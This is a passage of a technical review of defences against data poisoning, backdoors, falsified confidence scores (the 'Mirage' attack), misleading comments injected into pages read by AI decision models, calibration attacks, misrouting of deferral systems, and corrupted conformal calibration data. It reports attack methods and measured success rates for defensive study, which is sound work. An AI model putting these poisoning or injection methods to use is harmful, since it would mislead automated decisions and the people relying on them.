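The vote can also determine which cases to defer. With 100 parts and two possible answers, an operator who wants to guard against up to 10 poisoned examples can defer every case in which neither answer gets 61 votes. Every accepted answer is then the one the tool would have given without the poisoned examples. The attacker can still push honest claims below 61 votes and overload the staff with deferred cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lorenz and others that demonstrated such attacks on tools that abstain when they cannot certify an answer.

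Later work has improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several classifiers in a structured way, which raises the number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand, whereas the basic method assumes, usually too pessimistically, that a single false example can change any classifier's vote. It finds that this calculation helps considerably when the training data are split into few parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked records, where an attacker might falsify the links. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language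 Generation* (2026) gives what it describes as the first certificates for text generation, including an AI agent's choice of software tool.

### Certifying that an answer is correct

A certificate from voting shows that an answer would stay the same, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can certify that an answer is correct. For each case, the method returns an answer and a number η. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than a share η of the training data and the true rule belongs to a class of rules that the developer chose in advance.

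Suppose the insurer has 10,000 training records and a new claim to decide. The method finds the rule in the class that labels this claim "valid" and contradicts the fewest records, in this case 40. The best rule that labels it "invalid" contradicts 300. If the claim were really invalid, the true rule would contradict at least 300 records, and all of those records would have to be false because the true rule is never wrong. The claim must therefore be valid if fewer than 300 records are false, so the method returns "valid" with η = 299 ÷ 10,000, or 2.99%. If the best rules for both answers contradicted the same number of records, the method would abstain.

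An answer tolerates corruption of a share η of the records if every rule that contradicts at most that share gives the same answer. Balcan and colleagues call the set of cases with such answers the agreement region. An attacker who corrupts at most a share η can shrink this region but cannot cause a wrong answer within it. Under such an attack, the method is guaranteed to answer only the cases on which the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on up to 2η of the clean data. The factor is 2 because an attacker who relabels half of the records on which two rules differ makes the data fit both equally well. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can answer more cases.

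They also calculate how large the region is in a simple setting, where each case consists of d measurements spread evenly inside a ball and the true rule is a flat boundary through its centre. The share of cases without a guaranteed answer is at most

π√d × (2η + ε),

where ε allows for sampling error. With nine measurements, 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%, this is 19.8%, so the method answers over 80% of cases. With 5% poisoned, the limit is about 95%, and the guarantee covers hardly any cases.

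### An unchanged answer and a correct one

Balcan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tool that always gives the same answer. If the insurer's tool called every claim "valid", no amount of poisoning could change its answers. Its certificate of stability would be perfect, but the insurer would pay every fraudulent claim. A less extreme problem could easily occur in practice if the insurer's archive records many undetected frauds as "valid". In that case, 95 of 100 classifiers might call a new fraud "valid", and the certificate would guarantee that up to 44 poisoned examples could not change this wrong answer.

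The guarantee of a correct answer requires a stronger assumption, that the class of rules contains the true rule, and the data can't fully test this. In the example with 10,000 records, the best rule in the class contradicted 40 of them. Either at least 40 records are false or the true rule lies outside the class, and the insurer cannot tell which. Fraud changes over time and often depends on facts that are not in the file, so any simple class is unlikely to contain the true rule.

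Choosing a very broad class of rules does not help. A large neural network can usually fit all its training data and still give either answer on a new case. The best rule that answers "valid" and the best rule that answers "invalid" would then both fit every record, so the method would always abstain. Balcan and colleagues also consider classes in which no rule is perfect. They then give a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can cause a mistake only on a case that every low-error rule in the class would also get wrong.

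Levine and Feizi mention earlier defences that guarantee a tool's average accuracy on cases like those in the clean training data. This guarantee is little help against the fraudulent garage, because the tool could pay all of the garage's claims with almost no effect on average accuracy.

For deferral, a certificate of stability is useful mainly if the operator already has good evidence that the tool works well when trained on clean data. The certificate then shows that a limited amount of poisoning has not changed the answer. Neither type of certificate covers false calibration data or false material that the tool reads while deciding.

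### The cost of a certificate

Voting reduces accuracy because each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs in ten categories). The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and type of attack | Parts | Accuracy on clean data | Changes tolerated |
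|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, examples added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, examples added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, examples added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, examples added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, examples added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| Photographs, false labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs, false labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

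Digits are so easy to recognise that 20 examples per classifier are enough for an accurate vote. Photographs are harder, and when the training set was split into 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong more often than right. The defence against false labels loses much less accuracy because every classifier can still learn from all the photographs. An insurer that trusts its claim files but not their labels could therefore get far more protection for the same loss of accuracy.

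Voting can reduce accuracy more on larger tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. A single network was right 52.5% of the time. Splitting the training data into three parts and taking a vote among networks trained on each part reduced this to 35.9%, with a certificate that can cover at most one poisoned image. With 16 parts, accuracy was 18.3% and the certificate could cover at most eight. They suggest setting the number of parts to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples that one good classifier needs. An insurer with 500,000 past claims whose tool needs 5,000 to learn well could use about 100 parts.

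These methods need less computation than one might expect. Wang and Feizi gave each part a narrower network, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for the single large one. Classifying new images took six to eight times as long, depending on how many the computer processed at once. For each new case, the method of Balcan and colleagues must find the best-fitting rule for each possible answer, which can be very slow for complicated classes of rules. They give a fast version for flat boundaries and certain kinds of data.

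Certificates also leave many cases undecided. If an operator of the 50-part photograph classifier accepted only answers certified to withstand nine changes, the tool would answer correctly on only about half of the images and send nearly all the rest to a person. At that rate, the insurer's adjuster would receive close to 500 of every 1,000 claims instead of 200, and might then make more mistakes.

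These drawbacks are hard to avoid if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right. It implies that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each classifier uses the method that learns from the fewest examples. Finding methods that need fewer examples would then be the main way to get better certificates.

In practice, voting can protect against more poisoning than its certificate covers, but an operator can't count on the extra protection. In one of Wang and Feizi's tests, 1,281 poisoned images gave a single network a backdoor that worked 67% of the time. With voting across 16 parts of the data, the backdoor worked 0.35% of the time, although the certificate could cover only eight images. But when the trigger was a large, visible patch, 384 poisoned images made the backdoor work about 97% of the time, with or without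 voting.

Basic voting would require about 500 separately trained language models, all giving the same answer, to protect against the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. Training that many would cost far more than most developers could afford, and each model would learn from only a five-hundredth of the text.

### When the owner falsifies the uncertainty

All these defences assume that the tool's owner wants its confidence scores to be accurate. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender changes its model to give low confidence scores for those people, then appears cautious by sending them through a long review that many will abandon.

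To show that this is possible, the researchers retrained models to give nearly equal probabilities to every answer for a chosen group, with a slight lead for the correct one. If there are two possible answers, the correct one might get 60%. The model is still right about these people as often as before, so a test of accuracy finds nothing, but a threshold of 80% excludes them all. They call the attack Mirage and tested it on four real datasets:

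| Prediction | Group with lowered confidence | Accuracy in the group, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 |

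Calibration reveals the change because the model is right much more often than its scores suggest. Confidential Guardian, the researchers' proposed audit, therefore measures calibration on the auditor's reference dataset, a set of cases with known answers. The owner doesn't want to hand over the model, and the auditor can't just trust scores that the owner sends. The audit solves both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

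In the audit, the owner first commits to one model, which prevents a later switch. The owner then proves that the score for every reference case came from that model. Finally, the owner proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every group of cases with similar scores. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking every confidence group separately matters because the overall ECE can hide the problem. Suppose a reference set has 10,000 loan applicants. The lender has lowered the scores of 216 of them to 60%, and the model is right about 94% of these. Another 300 applicants have an accurate score of 60%. The model is right about 74% of all 516, which is 14 percentage points above their score, but this gap adds only 0.7 points to the overall ECE. The willow trees make up only 1% of the images, too few to raise ECE by 0.116 on their own, so the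 retraining probably changed the scores of other images too. A more careful owner might raise ECE less.

The audit also depends on whom the reference data include. If only 54 of the 216 targeted applicants were in the reference set, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and the model would pass an audit with a 10-point limit. In the researchers' tests, detection became less reliable as they removed more of the targeted group. An auditor therefore needs some idea of which group the owner might target, and enough members of that group in the reference data. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because a model built without bad intent can also be badly calibrated.

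The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so 10,000 applicants would take about 70 minutes. For the much larger network that estimates age, it takes about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph, so checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days unless the work were split between computers. The audit would also miss an outsider's backdoor unless the reference data happened to contain the trigger.

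## Confidence when inputs are falsified at the time of use

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still falsify the inputs for a case that a tool is about to decide. Tests on clean data will not reveal this vulnerability.

### Four effects of a falsified input

Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer 1 unit and an adjuster's review costs 0.1. A falsified claim can have any of four effects:

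| Effect | Example | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with high confidence | The tool had a 97% chance of being right, but a doctored invoice makes it accept a false claim | 0.97 |
| Right answer with false confidence | The tool correctly calls a €10,000 claim valid, but reports 81% instead of 99% | The insurer sets aside €1,800 too little |
| Needless deferral | The tool had a 97% chance of being right, but the claim goes to an adjuster with a 92% chance | 0.15 |
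| Deferral to the wrong expert | A claim for a kitchen fire goes to a car specialist with a 60% chance of being right, instead of a property specialist with a 95% chance | 0.35 |

A confident wrong answer does the most harm because nobody looks at the claim again. False confidence in a right answer does no harm if the insurer only pays or refuses claims and the score stays on the same side of the threshold. It does harm when something else depends on the score, as in the example, where the insurer sets aside the value of the claim times its probability of being valid. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that prices loans by estimated risk. If the estimates are too low, the lender faces unexpected defaults, and if they are too high, its loans are uncompetitive.

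A single needless deferral does little harm, but an attacker can cause many. Deferral to the wrong expert is hard to notice because sending a case to a specialist looks like caution.

### False comments and four decision models

In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (November 2026), Li and colleagues measured the first effect in four decision models. Each task showed a model a simulated web page with some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. For example, the user might ask the model to click "True" if A is greater than B. The 1,440 tasks covered six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty, with 30 tasks for each combination.

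Every task came in three versions that differed only in the comment. One comment was harmless. Another stated a false conclusion, for example that A is greater than B when B is greater. The third gave a false reading of the evidence, for example that both numbers are really negative, so that correct arithmetic leads to the wrong answer.

With harmless comments, the models were right 91.0% of the time on average, with an ECE of 2.6%. ECE rose to 36.7% with false conclusions and 36.1% with false readings. On 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two falsehoods led the model to the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The table gives accuracy, average confidence and ECE, all in percent:

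| Model | Harmless comment | False conclusion | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| OpenAI's Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

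False conclusions cut Jev 1.13's accuracy by 58 percentage points, to 36.8%, but its average confidence fell by less than 10 points, to 83.4%. The newer Jev 1.14 resisted false conclusions much better but did worse on false readings, so progress against one kind of falsehood is weak evidence of progress against the other. Luna Decisions was the only model whose confidence fell far enough to give some warning, and only with false readings.

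False conclusions misled the model more often on hard tasks, while false meanings did so more often on easy ones. Li and colleagues explain that when a calculation is too hard to do in a single pass, the model uses the result given in the comment. When a calculation is easy, the model does it reliably but with the false meanings, so skill at arithmetic does not protect it. Of the 1,365 tasks that Jev 1.13 got right with a harmless comment, it got only 13.4% right with both a false conclusion and false meanings.

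### Why a stricter threshold kept the errors

An operator might hope to remove these errors by accepting only very confident answers. For Jev 1.13, the wrong answers among those accepted were:

| Threshold | Harmless comment | False conclusion | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 of 1,440 (5.2%) | 910 of 1,440 (63.2%) | 913 of 1,440 (63.4%) |
| 0.80 | 9 of 1,251 (0.7%) | 696 of 924 (75.3%) | 586 of 700 (83.7%) |
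| 0.95 | 2 of 1,091 (0.2%) | 464 of 484 (95.9%) | 317 of 350 (90.6%) |

The false comments made Jev more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, the reverse of what a confidence threshold relies on. When a comment pointed to a wrong answer, Jev usually either followed it with high confidence or resisted it with reduced confidence. With false conclusions, 51% of its wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 4% of its right ones.

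In practice, most pages would be genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages contain a false conclusion and Jev performs as it did in the experiment. At a threshold of 0.80, it would accept about 62 ordinary errors and 48 that the attacker caused. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would cut these to 14 and 32, removing more than three-quarters of the ordinary errors but only a third of the attacker's.

The share of errors made with high confidence varies between models. Among tasks that Luna Decisions got right with a harmless comment, only 16% of the errors caused by false readings had a confidence of 0.8 or more, so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught most of the errors. The corresponding share for Decision-1 with false conclusions was 85%, and the same threshold would have missed most of its errors.

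### Cautious instructions and brief reasoning

Li and colleagues also tried two extra instructions. One told the model to ignore all outside information, and the other told it to weigh such information cautiously against the original records. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's answer, first with false conclusions and then with false readings:

| Model | No extra instruction | Ignore outside information | Weigh it cautiously |
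|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 62.4% / 60.7% | 7.7% / 12.4% | 43.8% / 66.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 18.9% / 70.6% | 3.5% / 9.5% | 11.9% / 73.3% |
| Luna Decisions | 63.0% / 42.7% | 50.2% / 33.1% | 48.1% / 34.7% |
| Decision-1 | 56.7% / 56.0% | 29.9% / 6.3% | 37.8% / 61.0% |

With caution, false conclusions succeeded less often for all four models, but false readings succeeded more often for three of them. A model can check a false conclusion by redoing the calculation. A false reading changes what the numbers seem to mean, so a model that takes the comment into account may include the falsehood in its calculation.

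Ignoring outside information worked much better for three of the models and brought Jev 1.13's ECE back below 4%. But these tasks could be done without the comment. An insurer cannot tell its tool to ignore everything a claimant writes, because the claimant's account is part of the evidence.

Brief reasoning helped against both kinds of falsehood. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with the ordinary GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same base model, on 48 of the tasks. Each task had two falsified versions, for 96 pages in total. With the cautious instruction, the results were:

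| Configuration | Right on falsified pages | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.5% | 0.29 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna without reasoning | 68.8% | 1.19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna with brief reasoning | 95.8% | 1.94 seconds |

The reasoning, which averaged only 28 tokens, accounts for just 27 of the 57 points gained. The other 30 came from switching to the ordinary interface without any reasoning, and Li and colleagues do not isolate the cause of that gain. The extra 1.7 seconds hardly matter for an insurance claim, but for software that makes 50 clicks in a row, they lengthen the wait from 14 seconds to 97. The comparison covers only accuracy and speed, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning model's remaining errors would have low confidence.

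### How far these results apply

The tasks are artificial in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Each page had a single correct answer that followed from intact records, while a real claims file is rarely so clear. The attacker knew the right answer but could write only in the comment. Li and colleagues fixed the false comments in advance, whereas a real attacker could try many versions.

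Other tests of Jev give very different rates. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, gave it 510 cases adapted from InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents. The malicious text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's action. The success rate was 1.8%, or 3.5% when the attacker could adjust the text after seeing Jev's scores. Attacks succeeded more often when Jev's original decision was close or the attacker controlled more of what Jev read. *DecisionRobust* (2026) added several kinds of malicious text to the situation or the instructions. In 49.6% of the cases Jev had originally got right, at least one version led it to the attacker's choice.

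The type of attack evidently matters a great deal, so an operator should test a tool on the kinds of false input it is likely to receive. In *DecisionRobust*, GLiNER2.5-Decide resisted altered inputs better than the other models, but it chose the option the attacker wanted in 55.3% of the cases with malicious text.

### Attacks on an image classifier's confidence

An attacker can also change the confidence score without changing the answer. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) did this to several classifiers by making small changes to images. The table shows ECE and average confidence for a standard network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. Its accuracy stayed at 88.1% and 97.2%, respectively.

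| Change in confidence | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 / 91.6% | 0.019 / 98.0% |
| Lower for every image | 0.540 / 46.5% | 0.396 / 59.1% |
| Higher for every image | 0.124 / 99.6% | 0.029 / 99.8% |
| Lower for right answers, higher for wrong ones | 0.606 / 50.2% | 0.419 / 59.7% |
| Random | 0.558 / 51.4% | 0.399 / 59.9% |

ECE understates the harm from raising every confidence score. On CIFAR-100 it rose only to 0.124 because the network was usually right. But with average confidence at 99.6%, nearly all wrong answers would pass any ordinary threshold.

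The attack in the fourth row does the most damage to calibration. For a classifier with accuracy q and K possible answers, confidence in a right answer can fall almost to 1 ÷ K, and confidence in a wrong one can rise to 1. The highest possible ECE is therefore

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this is 0.99. The measured 0.606 is lower because the researchers limited how long each attack could run.

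These attacks are also harder to detect than ones that change the answer. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary attacks from clean images with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 when a similar attack only lowered confidence, and to 0.52, close to chance, when the attack only raised confidence. Another detector did better on these two attacks, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.78 respectively.

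### Which defences held

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the most damaging attack. Temperature scaling did not help, with an ECE of 0.643 on CIFAR-100 under attack. The best defence overall was their own method, compression scaling, which moves low scores into a higher, narrower range. It reduced ECE under attack to 0.218 on CIFAR-100 and 0.097 on traffic signs.

Compression scaling assumes that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. It raises confidence scores but keeps them in roughly the same order, so it doesn't fix their ranking.

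Adversarial training gives a different kind of protection by training a network on altered inputs labelled with the correct answers. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested 23 image classifiers trained this way. On clean images, 21 of them were underconfident on average. When an attack raised their confidence, only nine were overconfident.

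The researchers explain this with a simplified model of two possible answers. If an answer is right with probability z and an attacker can shift its score by β, training settles on a confidence of

z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network reports a confidence of 0.82. An attacker then has to raise the confidence further to make the network overconfident, but an operator who defers cases below 0.85 would defer this one even if nobody had tampered with it.

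Emde and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Attacks that left accuracy unchanged raised an ordinary network's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2%, but an adversarially trained network's only from 9.0% to 13.5%. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that high ECE on clean images makes the most robust networks unsuitable where calibration matters, whereas Ledda and colleagues think operators can rely on them. For deferral, the choice depends mainly on whether staff have time to review the extra cases. Protection also varies between networks. One network that Ledda and colleagues tested distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.84, which fell to 0.35 when an attack raised its confidence in the unfamiliar ones.

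### Certified calibration

Defences that withstand known attacks may fail against new ones. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate the worst calibration that any sufficiently small change to the inputs could cause. They start with guarantees that, for each case, the answer will stay the same and the confidence will stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Researchers usually obtain these guarantees by classifying many copies of the input with random noise added and combining the results.

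The worst Brier score then follows directly. The attacker does most damage by pushing confidence down to l for every right answer and up to u for every wrong one:

worst Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × [Σ_right (1 − l_i)² + Σ_wrong u_i²]

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 of them right. Its Brier score is 0.09. If an attack within the permitted size can move each confidence score anywhere from 80% to 95%, the worst Brier score it can cause is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.126, with confidence lowered to 80% on the right answers and raised to 95% on the wrong ones.

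The worst ECE is harder to find because it also depends on how the scores fall into bins. Right and wrong answers in the same bin can cancel out, so the attacker may do better by moving some scores less than the limit allows. Emde and colleagues use an approximate search for the worst arrangement. The search may miss it, so their ECE figure is an estimate of the worst case and not a proven limit.

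They measure the size of a change by its radius, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 allows every pixel value to shift by about 0.9% of its range, or a few to shift much more. They also trained networks on inputs chosen to damage calibration:

| Radius | Answers certified as right | Estimated worst ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Estimated worst ECE, calibration-based training |
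|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training helped at larger radii, but worst-case ECE remained above 40%, which is of little use to an operator. On ImageNet, it improved results by only 1–2%. The method also requires a sensible measure of a "small" change. A false comment may reverse the meaning of a file by changing only a few words, so these guarantees do not cover the falsehoods that misled the decision models.

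### Deferral to the wrong expert

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the router that assigns each case to the tool or to one of several experts. A small change to the input can send a case to an unsuitable expert, or to a specific one the attacker has picked. An attacker might do this for money, for example by taking a share of the fee a specialist receives for each extra referral.

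Their defence, SARD, trains the router to keep its choice stable. The router gives each possible destination a score and sends the case to the highest. Suppose the right specialist scores 2.0 and the next expert 1.5. If a small change to the image can shift the difference by 0.7, it can redirect the case. SARD therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss for a destination = usual loss + ν × largest shift in score differences

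The largest shift is taken over all sufficiently small changes to the input, and ν sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. The full loss also weights each destination by the penalties the alternatives would incur.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that their approach is consistent even under the worst small changes to the input. Like the other consistency results for deferral, this proof does not certify any single case.

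They tested SARD on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of them deliberately weak:

| Images | Accuracy, standard router | Accuracy, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Altered to cause any wrong referral | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Altered to send cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 32.6 on images altered to cause any wrong referral, so its average accuracy is higher only if more than about 15% of images are altered this way. An operator who expects fewer attacks might still choose it if errors on attacked images would do more harm than errors on clean ones.

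SARD gave up less performance on clean data in other tasks. When finding objects in photographs, it scored 43.9 on a standard measure with clean images, against 44.4 for the earlier method, and 39.0 against 9.7 with altered ones. When predicting Californian house prices, both methods had an error of 0.17 on clean data. An attack raised the earlier method's error to 0.29 but left SARD's at 0.17. All these tests assume that the alteration fools only the router, but a doctored invoice, for example, might also fool the expert who receives it.

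### Forced abstention

Most defences turn some wrong answers into deferrals, so an attacker can also target the people who handle deferred cases. Ledda and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a hospital's system less certain about every patient. The attacker needs no medical knowledge, and the hospital orders unnecessary tests.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, study falsified inputs in a system that schedules machine maintenance. Their monitor checks predictions of a machine's remaining life, which cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. It sends predictions that break this rule to a human planner. They chose a physical rule partly because altered inputs void the usual guarantee of prediction sets, which are lists or ranges built to contain the true answer with a stated probability. The monitor greatly reduced the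 wrong decisions that a covert attacker could cause, and it sent only 2.7% of clean readings to a person. But an attacker who cannot change a decision may still be able to force deferrals and keep the system from doing its job.

A system's reliability therefore includes its availability, meaning its ability to keep handling its normal work. Suppose the insurer's adjusters can review 250 claims a day and the tool normally defers 200. If an attacker forces another 100 deferrals a day, the backlog grows by 50 claims a day and reaches 500 after ten working days. The insurer may then lower its threshold to clear the queue, and the tool will start accepting doubtful claims, including forged ones. Emde and colleagues describe another way to disrupt a system, in which an attacker worsens the tool's calibration until an operator who monitors it withdraws the tool.

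Screening inputs for attacks can create the same overload. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested Jev, specialised classifiers and a language model on detecting malicious text in 47,611 examples. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each method had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to a person.

Abstention can still be worthwhile when people falsify their own data. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who chooses the best abstention rule, given how people will respond to it, does at least as well as one who cannot abstain. However, an operator may not know enough about the people who might cheat to find that rule.

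Forced abstention is at least easier to notice than a confident error, because the acceptance rate falls. The operator still has to decide in advance what happens to deferred cases when no reviewer is free. Paying these claims automatically would reward the attacker, but honest customers would suffer if the operator refused them all.

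## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, and how corruption breaks them

Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, rather than a confidence score for one answer. The operator chooses in advance the probability that the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, but it depends on the calibration data and on how closely new cases resemble them.

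### How to build a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and some calibration data. Suppose the insurer has 99 calibration claims and wants 90% coverage, so the accepted chance of a miss, α, is 0.1.

1. Give each calibration claim a score that is high when the tool did badly on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer.
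2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new claim, score every possible answer in the same way, and list each answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A claim with a 92% probability of being valid gets a set with one answer, "valid". A claim with a 55% probability gets both answers.

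If k is larger than n, there is no score to use as a cutoff, so the set must contain every possible answer. For 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine calibration cases.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof considers the 99 calibration scores together with the new claim's score for its right answer, which nobody knows yet. It assumes that the 100 claims are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1 in 100.

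The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score has one of the 90 lowest ranks among the 100, so the probability is 90%. In general,

Pr(set contains the right answer) = k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives this exact value. Rounding up adds at most 1 ÷ (n + 1) to the target, and ties can only raise coverage further. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) includes a version of the proof for independent cases and states that exchangeability is enough. The proof does not require an accurate model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

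### What the guarantee leaves out

Exchangeability fails if new claims differ systematically from the calibration claims, or if someone has altered either group. The coverage proof then no longer applies.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is only an average over cases. If 90% of claims come from cities, sets that cover 95% of city claims and 45% of village claims have exactly 90% coverage overall. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data. An operator can use a separate cutoff for each known group, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own.

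The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples the insurer might have drawn. With 99 scores, the true coverage of a particular cutoff has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so coverage of 85% or 95% would not be surprising. With 999, it is about 1 point.

### From set size to deferral

A prediction set gives a simple rule for deferral. If the set contains one answer, the tool acts on it, and if it contains several, the case goes to a person. A set can also be empty. With a cutoff of 0.4, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.6, so a claim with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets an empty set. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) treats an empty set as an abstention that needs a person's attention.

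Coverage of 90% does not mean that 90% of the tool's own decisions are right. When there are only two possible answers, a set with both always contains the right one, so all the misses fall on the other claims. If the tool decides half of 1,000 claims, 100 misses among those 500 decisions would be an error rate of 20%. In general, if coverage is at least 1 − α,

selective risk ≤ α ÷ acceptance rate.

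The insurer's tool with a confidence threshold of 0.80 decided 800 of 1,000 claims and got 40 wrong. As prediction sets, these results have 96% coverage and a selective risk of 5%. An insurer that wants a 5% error rate among the tool's decisions would need a coverage target well above 90%. Unlike Chow's rule, the conformal cutoff does not account for the costs of errors and reviews unless the operator chooses α with those costs in mind.

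### Ten false scores out of 99

Suppose an insider wants the insurer's sets to miss the right answer more often. The tool's worst mistakes have the highest calibration scores. For example, an invalid claim that the tool called valid with 95% confidence has a score of 0.95. If the insider changes the recorded answer to "valid", the score falls to 0.05.

The effect of ten such changes depends on which scores the insider replaces:

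| Change to the 99 scores | New cutoff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90th smallest of 99 | 90% |
| 10 random scores become very low | 80th smallest of the 89 untouched scores | 80 ÷ 90 = 88.9% |
| The 10 highest scores become very low | 80th smallest of the original 99 | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| 10 random scores become very high | A false score above all the genuine ones | 100%, with every answer listed |

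When the ten replaced scores are picked at random, about nine of them were already below the cutoff, so lowering them changes little. Replacing the ten highest scores instead moves the cutoff down by ten ranks and does nine times as much damage.

With a large calibration set, replacing a randomly chosen share δ of the scores with very low ones gives coverage of (1 − α − δ) ÷ (1 − δ), while replacing the highest scores instead gives 1 − α − δ. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) prove in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* that the first figure is the worst case for random contamination. They also show that very high scores can make prediction sets grow without limit once such scores make up a share α of the total. This happens in the last row, where ten of 99 scores is just over 10%.

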